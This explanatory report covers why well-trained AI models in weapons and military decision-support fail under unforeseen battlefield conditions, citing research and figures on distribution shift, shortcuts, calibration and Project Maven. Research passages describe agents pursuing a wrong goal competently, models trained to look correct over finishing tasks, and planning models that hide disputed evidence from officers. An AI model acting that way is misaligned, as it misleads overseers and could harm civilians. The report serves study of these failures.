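# Why well-trained AI models fail in unforeseen battlefield conditions, and how system complexity adds to the risk

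## What do "well-trained" and "unforeseen conditions" mean for AI in weapons?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets in drone footage, steer munitions in their last seconds of flight, help shoot down incoming drones and sift intelligence. Much of the newer software relies on machine learning, in which engineers collect examples and a program works out from them its own way to tell a tank from a tractor. The result, called a model, can do very well on the kind of examples its developers collected and badly in a place or season they left out. Forces at war repeatedly face such places and seasons. The model also usually works with cameras, radio links, other software and people, and an error can start in any of them or in the way they fit together.

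### Training, testing and the score

In a hypothetical example, an army wants software that finds vehicles in video from small drones. Its engineers film 50,000 frames over one summer, and people draw a box around every vehicle. The engineers set aside 10,000 frames and train the model on the other 40,000. The model is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers, and it produces estimates of where the vehicles are in each frame. A training program measures how far these estimates are from the hand-drawn boxes and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the training frames, the errors become small.

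Small errors on those 40,000 frames prove little, since the model may have memorised them, so the engineers test it on the 10,000 frames they held out. If it finds 95 of every 100 vehicles there and raises few false alarms, it is well trained by the usual standard. But the held-out frames come from the same drones, fields and summer as the rest, so the score is good evidence of how the model will perform on similar footage but weak evidence of how it will perform on anything else.

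The technical name for "that kind" is the training distribution, which is the range and mix of situations represented in the data a model learned from. To see why the mix matters, suppose the army had also filmed on a few snowy days, so that 2% of the vehicles in its data stand in snow. Suppose too that the detector finds 95 in 100 vehicles in summer scenes but only 40 in 100 in snow. A test on the same mix gives 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 40, or about 94 in 100, which looks fine. In a winter month when 80% of the vehicles stand in snow, the same model finds 0.20 × 95 + 0.80 × 40, or 51 in 100. The difference between the situations a model was built on and those in which it is now used is called a distribution shift. A single frame unlike anything in the data, such as a truck half hidden by smoke from burning oil, is called an out-of-distribution input.

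Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, use the word "brittleness" for the often rapid fall in performance when an AI system leaves the contexts of its training data, including after changes that a person would expect to be irrelevant. They add that engineers who repeatedly test and adjust a model in one setting can accidentally fit it to that setting. In their example, a weapon trained on data from many climates but validated only in temperate Europe may do poorly in the tropics, even though the training data covered them. The term "well-trained" therefore means little unless one also knows what data the model learned from and where its developers tested it.

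Project Maven, the US military's main AI programme, had a problem similar to the invented case. Maven began in 2017 with software for finding objects in drone video. According to a 2026 policy paper by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, its image-recognition software had at first learned mainly from data gathered during the American years in Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine and US staff used Maven to track the movement of refugees there, it proved of little use. The scenes were outside the software's training distribution; it had no bug in the ordinary sense. The remedy was to collect satellite images of Ukraine and add them to the training data.

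### Who failed to foresee what

Armies can foresee snow, and the engineers in the example could have told commanders that they had filmed none. They could also have written down the system's limits as daylight, clear air, no snow and a flying height under 300 metres. This would be an operating envelope, the stated set of conditions in which tests have shown that a system works. Unlike the training distribution, which is a fact about the data, the envelope is drawn up by people, who can make it too wide.

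The US directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a new senior review when a modified version of an approved weapon has substantially different targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures, so that it falls outside the earlier approval.

Other conditions are missing from the list because nobody thought of them. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an article on a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, gives two examples. If testing reveals that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers know to look for that error. If an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several clustered radiators for a group of people, and no test ever included radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt the output until after the shooting. Since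 nobody thought to exclude radiators by name, as they might exclude snow, the envelope would exclude them only by luck, for instance if it happened to exclude towns.

The same gap appears in official definitions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as performing as required under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The summer test score is evidence about reliability but provides almost no evidence about robustness. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that widening the range of conditions a system must handle adds variables, which makes it harder for designers and operators to predict where the system will stop performing dependably.

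### What makes a battlefield unlike the data

For the vehicle detector, the sources of trouble include these:

- Weather and light. Snow covers outlines and smoke removes them. Popular Science imagines a camera trained in the desert glare of White Sands Missile Range that misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning.
- Terrain. A model that learned vehicles against forest may misidentify them against sand, an example that Simmons-Edler and colleagues give.
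- Damaged sensors. A cracked lens or a failing thermal camera produces pictures that nobody filmed for the training set.
- Jamming, the use of radio noise to block signals. It can cut the link to the pilot, disrupt satellite navigation, or leave the video with blocks and frames missing.
- New equipment, and old equipment with new shapes, such as a tank under an improvised cage.
- Mixed civilian and military traffic. Soldiers ride in pick-up trucks and farmers tow things that resemble guns, so that even the person drawing the boxes may be unsure of the right label.
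- Deception. An enemy who knows that a detector is overhead has every reason to supply it with decoys.

These also occur together. Seven conditions, each simply present or absent, already make 128 combinations, and real smoke and real snow come in degrees.

Collecting more data helped Maven, but data from real war are scarce. Wars are infrequent, armies keep much of their footage secret, and data from future wars don't exist yet. Developers rely instead on exercises, test ranges and simulation, which are more orderly than combat. The UN institute's report, as Popular Science quotes it, concludes that battlefield data will always vary more than "the limited sample of data" developers use to build and check a system.

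### What armed forces use AI for, and what a failure does

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that AI in the US military still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and that drones still need considerable attention from their pilots. How dangerous a wrong output is depends heavily on what stands between the model and the weapon.

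An attack drone may have no safeguard against its model's mistakes. Target recognition software picks an object out of the camera image, and terminal guidance steers the munition onto it during the final approach, often after jamming has cut the pilot's link. One current example is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition, which searches an area for a target and then crashes into it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the V2U as reportedly able to perceive, choose and attack a target without an operator. If the model on such a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the drone hits the bus, and without a radio link nobody can call it back.

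Automated air defence may fire on a friendly or civilian aircraft, or it may let a missile through. The Phalanx gun that protects ships, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot are decades old, and all can, under defined conditions, engage targets without a person triggering each shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses that Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules, so engineers can trace an error afterwards, which is much harder with a trained model. Unlike the vehicle detector, these systems don't learn from training data, but they can still fail when events violate their programmers' assumptions. AI is now entering air defence too. The anti-drone system Merops took part in a NATO live-fire demonstration in Poland in November 2025.

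A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to the people who decide, so at least one person stands between its output and a strike. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways sketch how such a tool works. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already nearby, and the system offers a munition with a larger blast and a revised estimate of the harm. A mistaken entry reaches the commander in the same format as the correct ones. The mistake may also recur, since the same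 model ranks every target. Steckler reports that AI systems have significantly increased the speed and scale of US airstrikes in Iran.

Intelligence staff also use language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Maven reportedly uses Anthropic's model Claude, and US forces reportedly used Claude in operations against Iran in 2026. If a model misreads a message, the error can enter an assessment as fact, and senior readers see the conclusion without the message. Distribution shift is harder to see here than snow on a lens. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a decision-support model that developers reward for advice in line with existing doctrine. It may do poorly against an enemy with irregular tactics, which are hard to anticipate in training data. They also warn that developers and the military may not have tested commercial models enough for this work.

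### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop but which don't need approval to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may track, prioritise and home in on them by itself. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the target groups on their screens, and software could keep each drone on course if the signal dropped. Those drones are therefore nearer the semi-autonomous class.

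The boundary is not always clear. The directive's examples of a specific target group include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against such a formation 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance spotted it, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks in the area, and whether the operator has still selected them.

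Autonomy in this sense is separate from machine learning. In the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could find and attack radar transmitters by itself using simple tracking functions. Maven uses modern AI but is not an autonomous weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the directive doesn't cover decision-support systems such as Maven because they are not autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. These definitions may change. The department first issued the directive in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and in June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the 2023 text within 90 days.

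### Three kinds of failure

The Department of Defense defines "failure" broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended function. The causes it lists include coding errors, jamming, faulty human-machine interaction and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". It most wants to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. It does not ask for zero risk, which a weapon could achieve only by never firing. Understanding why weapons fail requires dividing this broad definition of failure into narrower categories.

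The model's output may be wrong. For example, the detector may mark a snow-covered haystack as a truck, or miss the truck beside it. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company showed off a video of an algorithm that could supposedly tell military from civilian vehicles. Popular Science reports that the algorithm marked a person walking in a car park and a tree as identical targets. An error can also cause harm far from the system that made it. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the UN institute's report, describes a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as almost empty of civilians, and soldiers who act on the rating with no time to check it. A correct rating would have prevented the resulting harm.

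People may also misuse a correct output. Nobody trained the detector to tell an army truck from a baker's van. If it marks the van as a vehicle, and a hurried officer puts every marked vehicle on the target list, the strike hits the van even though the model made no error. Rosen and Anderson-Samways distinguish these institutional failures from technical ones, and argue that even a technically reliable system can lead to grave errors where working conditions undermine people's judgement. The institutional failures they list include automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This bias can do harm when the output is correct, as with the van, and it also removes the check that might have caught a wrong output.

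Some faults arise only when parts interact. Suppose the detector correctly finds an enemy truck at a crossroads at 10:00 and sends the position onward. Jamming slows the network, which stores the message and delivers it intact at 10:20, as its designers intended. The targeting software labels each report with the time it arrives, which was harmless when messages took a second. The officer sees what appears to be a fresh sighting, follows the rules for one and approves a strike on the crossroads, where a bus now stands. More snow in the training data would not have prevented this, and the officer read the screen correctly. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for accidents that arise in this way from a system's complexity and the tight links between its parts.

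## Why can a model that passed its tests fail in new conditions?

A test score estimates an average. If the vehicle detector finds 95% of 10,000 held-out vehicles, the sampling error should be less than half a percentage point either way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) compares the score to a contract that covers only a model's average performance on future data drawn from the training distribution.

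In symbols, let x be an input, such as a video frame, and y the correct answer for it, such as "vehicle" or "no vehicle". P(x, y) is how often each pairing of scene and answer occurs. The contract holds if

P_train(x, y) = P_use(x, y)

A model's test score is a reliable guide to its performance in use only if each kind of scene appears as often as it did in the test data and has the same correct answers. Otherwise, the model may do slightly worse, much worse or even better than it did on the test.

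A test score can mislead even when the test data match field conditions. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School report, describe a model that identifies aircraft parts, most of them from fixed-wing aircraft. The model could misidentify every helicopter part and still score well. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software that uses machine learning, adds that a model's errors cluster on particular kinds of input. The same input also usually produces the same mistake, so running a detector again on the same image of a truck in snow is unlikely to correct the error.

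The way engineers choose test examples can also inflate a model's score. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so if engineers pick the test frames at random, the training set will contain near-copies of them. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, avoids random splits of radar images for this reason.

### How the distribution can change

P(x, y) equals P(x) × P(y | x), and it also equals P(y) × P(x | y). The vertical bar means "given", so P(y | x) is the chance that y is the right answer given the input x. Each standard kind of distribution shift changes one of these factors.

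In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and correct answers, P(y | x), stays the same. Kroll and Berzins imagine a targeting system that its developers test on land in a temperate zone and that a navy then uses near deserts, where dust clouds are common. The model can do worse at recognizing a truck in dust, even though the correct answer is still "truck", because it only approximates the relation between images and answers. Training makes that approximation good where examples are plentiful. Errors on rare scenes add little to the total training loss, so they can remain.

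In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Kroll and Berzins give the example of software that detects periscopes. Nearly all real pictures of the sea contain no periscope, so developers may add simulated ones to have enough examples to train on. If half the training pictures contain a periscope, the model is tuned for conditions in which periscopes are far more common than they really are. On a real patrol, most of its alarms may be false, even if periscopes look exactly as they did in the simulation.

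In concept drift, P(y | x) changes, so the same image now has a different correct label. Suppose that in spring the white pick-ups in a district carry farmers, and by autumn a militia is using identical ones to move mortars. Training on more footage from the spring would only reinforce the old label. Kroll and Berzins use the term more loosely, for any change in the world that leaves a model out of date, including a new enemy vehicle. Under the strict definition, a new vehicle is mainly a new kind of input.

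The snow example is a covariate shift, and the detector itself does not change when winter comes. Two rival detectors, set beside the original on a winter front where 70% of the vehicles stand in snow, show how poor a guide the test score can be:

| Detector | Clear weather | Snow | Test set (2% snow) | Winter front (70% snow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 40% | 93.9% | 56.5% |
| Improved in clear weather | 99% | 40% | 97.8% | 57.7% |
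| Improved in snow | 95% | 80% | 94.7% | 84.5% |

An army that chooses a detector by its test score will buy the second one, which in winter will find 27 fewer vehicles in every 100 than the third.

### Shortcuts

This comparison doesn't explain the original detector's 40%. One reason a model may do so badly in snow is that it learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Training can use any feature that reduces error on that data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's known problems were symptoms of shortcut learning. *Planning for Mistakes* mentions models that label dogs in snow as wolves and miss cows on beaches. In the best-known military example, a network supposedly told Soviet tanks from others by the lighting in the photographs, but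 Kroll and Berzins call that story "likely apocryphal".

Radar provides better evidence. Synthetic aperture radar makes images of the ground by day or night and in any weather. For over 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public set of these images that shows ten types of military vehicle. Modern networks score about 99% on it. Shaya blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes the effect to the texture of the ground and to how much the vehicles stand out from it, which is similar for all types.

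That result shows only that a network could use the background as a shortcut. A network given the whole image might still rely on the vehicle, which alone is enough for 98.5% accuracy. Shaya's second experiment is better evidence that networks use the background. It used a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, and the networks were trained on two plain scenes and tested on a factory, a town and woodland. Accuracy was 96.8% on held-out images from the training scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. A network given only a square around each vehicle reached 30.8% on the new scenes, so the background had lowered accuracy, but most of the loss remained. The squares also included some ground around the vehicle, so the background may account for more than those 8 points, but it does not obviously explain the whole fall.

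Larger or more specialised models may not do better. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a general radar model first trained on about 180,000 radar images. On images with the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 4 to 6 points higher than the ordinary network, which suggests that it picks up more from the background. The two models scored almost the same on complete images, so the standard test would not have revealed this difference.

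Making a model larger doesn't reliably stop it from relying on the surroundings in photographs either. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that match pictures with text. In one test, the models had to say whether a car was a city type or a country type. The car was pasted onto a matching or mismatched background, beside a matching or mismatched object such as a traffic light or a cow, and each model was scored on its accuracy for its worst combination. Two models that scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on this one. Guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so 31.2% is what we would expect if the surroundings were driving the answer. The correlation between model size and score was 0.68 on ImageNet but 0.05, effectively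 zero, on this test. The largest model had 3.6 billion adjustable numbers, so the study doesn't cover the biggest current systems. However, *MVI-Bench* (2025), which tests large vision-language models with misleading images, concludes that shortcuts remain hard to remove when training supplies right answers without reasons.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues found that two models trained in the same way on the same data often have different faults, so the data can't be the only source of trouble. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data but differently in other conditions.

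The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is a model of an epidemic. Suppose each infected person passes the disease to β others a day and stays infectious for D days. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 days gives 0.3, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 days. Both pairs fit the early data equally well but forecast different epidemics. In the paper, two such fits predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. The software returns one fit or the other depending on the value at which it happens to start its search.

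A neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, which makes many more such ties possible. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the arbitrary choices in training, such as the model's starting values. On the ordinary test set, the copies scored almost the same, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

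The researchers then tested all 50 on damaged versions of the test pictures. Heavy pixelation lowered every copy's score and cut the average to 19.7%. The standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times its earlier value, so most copies scored between about 15% and 25%. A copy's score on the ordinary test was of little or no use in predicting how well it would do on the damaged pictures. Larger models first trained on 300 million images did much better on average, scoring 55.5% on pixelated pictures, but their scores still varied far more on damaged pictures than on clean ones.

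The same team found the effect in software for detecting eye disease. Ten models, again different only in their seed, performed about equally on images from the types of camera in their training data, but their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from that data. Similarly, an army that fits a new sensor to its drones may have a model that works with it, but can't tell from the old test.

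Underspecification and shortcuts overlap, since identical training runs can produce models that rely on different shortcuts. But *Planning for Mistakes* warns that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. Both can be true, as when all 50 copies did badly on pixelated pictures but some did worse than others.

### High confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A model that fails in new conditions would do less harm if its confidence also fell, because an operator could then disregard its output. Image classifiers compute a raw score for each category and convert the scores into shares that add up to 100%. They usually do this with the softmax formula, which gives category k the share e^(f_k) / Σ e^(f_j), where f_k is its raw score and the sum covers all categories. The shares depend only on the gaps between raw scores. With two categories, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring one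 88%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. Because the shares add up to 100% for any input, a classifier with only the categories "tank" and "truck" must divide its confidence between them even when the camera shows a burning haystack.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of network can be almost fully confident in its predictions on inputs far from its training data. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw scores change linearly with the input. Scaling up almost any input eventually moves it into a region that extends forever. From then on, the gap between the highest score and the others grows at a constant rate, and confidence approaches 100%. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because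 pixels have a maximum brightness and so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. But it shows that confidence doesn't necessarily fall as inputs become less like the training data.

A model's confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs, but not reliably. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was an early large comparison of how distribution shift affects accuracy and calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Recent models still have the problem. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) gave two small models 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers, and damaged the pictures in several ways. In the darkest pictures, the accuracy of one model, Qwen2-VL-2B, fell from 99% to 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while its average stated confidence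 was still 87%. Ferdous also measured the probability that the model assigned internally to the words of its answer. Under milder damage, this probability separated right answers from wrong ones well, but in the darkest pictures it hardly fell and was little better than chance at identifying errors.

This is a small study with artificially darkened pictures, but other papers report similar problems. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a larger related model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave about 99.9% confidence to every answer on one test, including the 44.4% that were wrong. The way the paper computes confidence for short answers may explain part of this. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a method for training language models to give better confidence estimates. The method helped on question sets outside the training distribution, but the paper says that calibration there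 "remains challenging". None of the models tested is among the largest current ones, but small models matter for weapons because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only models that run on board.

### The wrong goal, competently pursued

Besides training models to identify what they see, engineers can use reinforcement learning to train software to choose actions. The program, called an agent, tries actions in a simulated world and receives a numerical reward when it does what its designers want. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Outside its training distribution, the agent may act incompetently, or it may skilfully pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

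*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. A program keeps generating new levels, so the agent cannot memorise a route. In training, the coin always stood at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Further experiments suggested that it had learned to move right rather than, for instance, to find the wall.

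An agent that runs through a level will hit some coins by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often it would collect a coin it could not see. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, reports that its standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without that comparison, the standard agent's score could look like partial success. The paper suggests that its small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava.

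Langosco and colleagues then found that the agent did far better in the test when just 2% of its training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to handle coins placed anywhere.

A strike drone trained in a simulator where the enemy launcher always stands at the end of a road might learn to fly to the end of the road rather than to find the launcher. In the field, it would evade fire and navigate well, then hit whatever was parked there. It would probably do more damage than a drone that got lost.

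More recent work suggests that this behaviour follows a pattern. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 combinations outside their training. For about 90% of held-out pairs, a simple ranking of the objects for each agent correctly predicted which one the agent would reach more often. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour, and goals from a first round of training persisted after a second round with a different goal. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, however, the agent chose by colour rather than shape 89% of the time, so developers cannot assume that the same feature will matter most in every design.

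*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of systems that act through language models, warns that training these models on people's feedback may reward looking correct instead of finishing the task. In a long series of actions, a small difference between the two can affect many later steps before anyone notices. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralisation with the newer finding that further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, can make a language model behave badly across many others. Armed forces that adapt commercial models to narrow tasks therefore have reason to test them far outside those tasks.

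### Why more of the same data does not help

Another million summer frames would narrow the margin of error around the detector's test score, but the share of snow would stay at 2%. If the background predicts the vehicle in the first 50,000 frames, it will also predict it in the next million from the same fields, and a network will still reduce its errors by using it. Models that perform equally well on the training distribution can still do so after the new frames are added. Ordinary training also doesn't set a target for how confident a model should be on kinds of input missing from its training data.

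*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding point for agents. The total reward in each situation is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training may stop when the average reward is slightly below the best possible. For example, if the right goal and a wrong one call for different behaviour in 1% of training situations, an agent with the wrong goal loses reward only in those situations, and at most 1 in each. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.01, so training that allows a shortfall of 0.02 can accept it. The same is true whenever the share of situations in which the two goals call for different behaviour is no greater than the allowed shortfall. Generating more situations in the same proportions does not change this. The theorem does not prove that the wrong goal will survive training, only that it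 can.

Researchers have also studied a remedy in which a second program keeps searching for situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. If the agent ignores the coin, this program tends to move the coin. In theory, the method rules out goal misgeneralisation, but only in situations that the simulator can produce and for which the designers have specified the right reward. In experiments, the method helped, though agents still sometimes learned the wrong goal.

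Adding training data for only some targets can make a model worse at recognising the rest. Shaya tested radar recognition at viewing angles 45° away from the nearest angle in the training data. When no vehicle type had training images at the test angle, accuracy was 22.4%. When most types had such images, accuracy on the few that did not was 9.0%, and the network mistook most images of those few for types it had seen from that angle. An army that updates its image library for most enemy vehicles may therefore become worse at recognising the ones it missed.

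### Why distance from the training data is a poor guide

Accuracy tends to fall as conditions move away from the training data, but too unevenly for commanders to set a safe margin and stay inside it. In Shaya's experiments, average accuracy was 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39% when the gap was 30°, and 26% when it was 45°. But individual results at the 15° gap ranged from 36.7% to 72.5%. A network trained at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°, while one trained at 45° scored 41.6% at 60°.

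Visible damage to a picture also doesn't predict failure well. The models that Ferdous tested coped with most of the blur, compression, glare and tilt, even though a person would notice these at once. Cutting the brightness to 30%, with some added noise, reduced the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B by 7 points. Cutting it to 15% reduced accuracy by another 70 points. A test that stopped at 30% would have missed this second drop.

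The same change in conditions can affect two models differently, even if they had the same test score, because they can give different weights to the features of a scene. In a mathematical analysis of a simple type of network, D'Amour and colleagues took models with the same test error and applied a small shift aimed at one of them. Its error tripled, while the error of an independently trained model barely changed. An enemy can search for such weak points, but new conditions can also expose them by chance. A useful measure of how far new conditions are from the training conditions would therefore have to weight each feature as the particular model does.

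## How far does performance fall, and does broader training help?

Distance from the training data is a poor guide to how well a model will perform, so engineers have to test it in the new conditions. Public measurements of military systems are scarce and mostly old. The most detailed recent measurements come from simulations, several of which are civilian.

### Early results from the US military

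In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The Air Force then fed it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence in its answers was 90%.

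The 90% therefore measures the program's confidence, and we don't know how far its accuracy fell, because Simpson gave no figure for the first sensor. The test does show that the program was very badly calibrated. An operator who trusted the stated confidence would have expected 90 correct answers in 100 and received about 25. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so we can't tell which change caused the errors. Simpson blamed the training data. More varied data would be the obvious remedy, but an air force may have plenty of overhead imagery and very little from other angles, and Russian and Chinese missiles are hard to photograph. Researchers increasingly fill such gaps with synthetic images made from real ones.

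Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Project Maven's software did so about 60% of the time, and about 30% in snow. The report opens with a 2020 exercise in which the software picked a decommissioned tank out of satellite images, and soldiers confirmed the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces that opening.

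*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, puts the system's success rate at 70% in Afghanistan, where the ground was dusty and yellow, and 30% in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10% and 30%. The software failed to recognise tanks or objects in snow, and it could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so it was no use for assessing damage after a strike.

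These figures may not all measure the same thing. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that Maven's first algorithm was about 80% accurate a week into its combat trials. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, says that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Both could be true. If a video shows 100 vehicles and the software marks 80 of them, along with 120 rocks and trees, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 60% of its marks are wrong.

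Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it was also still producing ten false detections for every square kilometre it assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, searching an area 20 kilometres by 20 would produce 4,000. All these figures are old, and the public can't check the accuracy of the version US forces now use because, as Kraus notes, the programme is exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

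### Missing and contradictory reports

Language models that help to plan operations face a different kind of change, in which the reports they work from are incomplete or wrong. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Each model had to command one side and draft a plan. Three language models then graded the plan on its choice of targets, use of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops, and the researchers converted the result to a scale from 0 to 1.

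With complete information, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.84. When the researchers deleted sentences from each scenario, its score fell to 0.82 with 20% of them missing, 0.74 with 40%, and 0.52 with 60%. Contradictions lowered the score more than missing information did. When the researchers replaced 40% of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, the score fell to 0.48.

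When a lot of information was missing, models rarely became more cautious or asked for more. If they had troop numbers but no details of terrain or nearby civilians, they often based the whole decision on comparing the numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. An officer who received the resulting plan might see no sign that the evidence was disputed.

The scores don't show how much of the decline is brittleness, because any planner does worse with 60% of the briefing missing and Li and colleagues did not give human officers the same test. Opus 4.6 was also one of the three graders. The researchers compared the graders with human experts on 27 scenarios, but the detailed results concern legal judgements, not tactical ones. The researchers ran the tests in January and February 2026, so the exact scores are weak evidence about the newest systems.

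Even with complete information, scores varied with the setting. Opus scored 0.94 in open or desert terrain and 0.80 in cities, while DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, scored 0.85 and 0.64. Every model also did best on conventional wars between states. Li and colleagues think this is because the models' training texts cover such wars well. But cities and insurgencies are harder in themselves, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference.

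### Small changes to familiar tasks

Civilian robotics allows cleaner experiments because researchers can change one thing at a time while keeping the task the same. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 models that control simulated robots in tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It applied 22 static shifts, which are changes made before the robot starts and left in place. These altered, among other things, the position of objects, the camera, the wording of the instruction and the robot's starting state.

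Without the changes, the models succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of attempts. Averaged over the 22 changes, they succeeded in 33.9% to 71.2%, with each model losing between 25.1 and 41.8 percentage points. Another 20 changes, made while the robot was already working, lowered success by an average of 26.5 points. In some cases, the researchers removed the object the robot was supposed to pick up, and it made the usual grasping movement anyway.

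The success rate in familiar conditions was again a poor way to choose between models. FastWAM succeeded 97.8% of the time in familiar conditions and 55.9% under the static shifts, while π0.5 went from 93.3% to 66.7%. One change to how the robot carried out its movements left 15 of the 17 models with a success rate of 5% or less, but the other two succeeded 71.7% and 86.7% of the time. A buyer who had tested only one of those two would have thought the change was fairly harmless.

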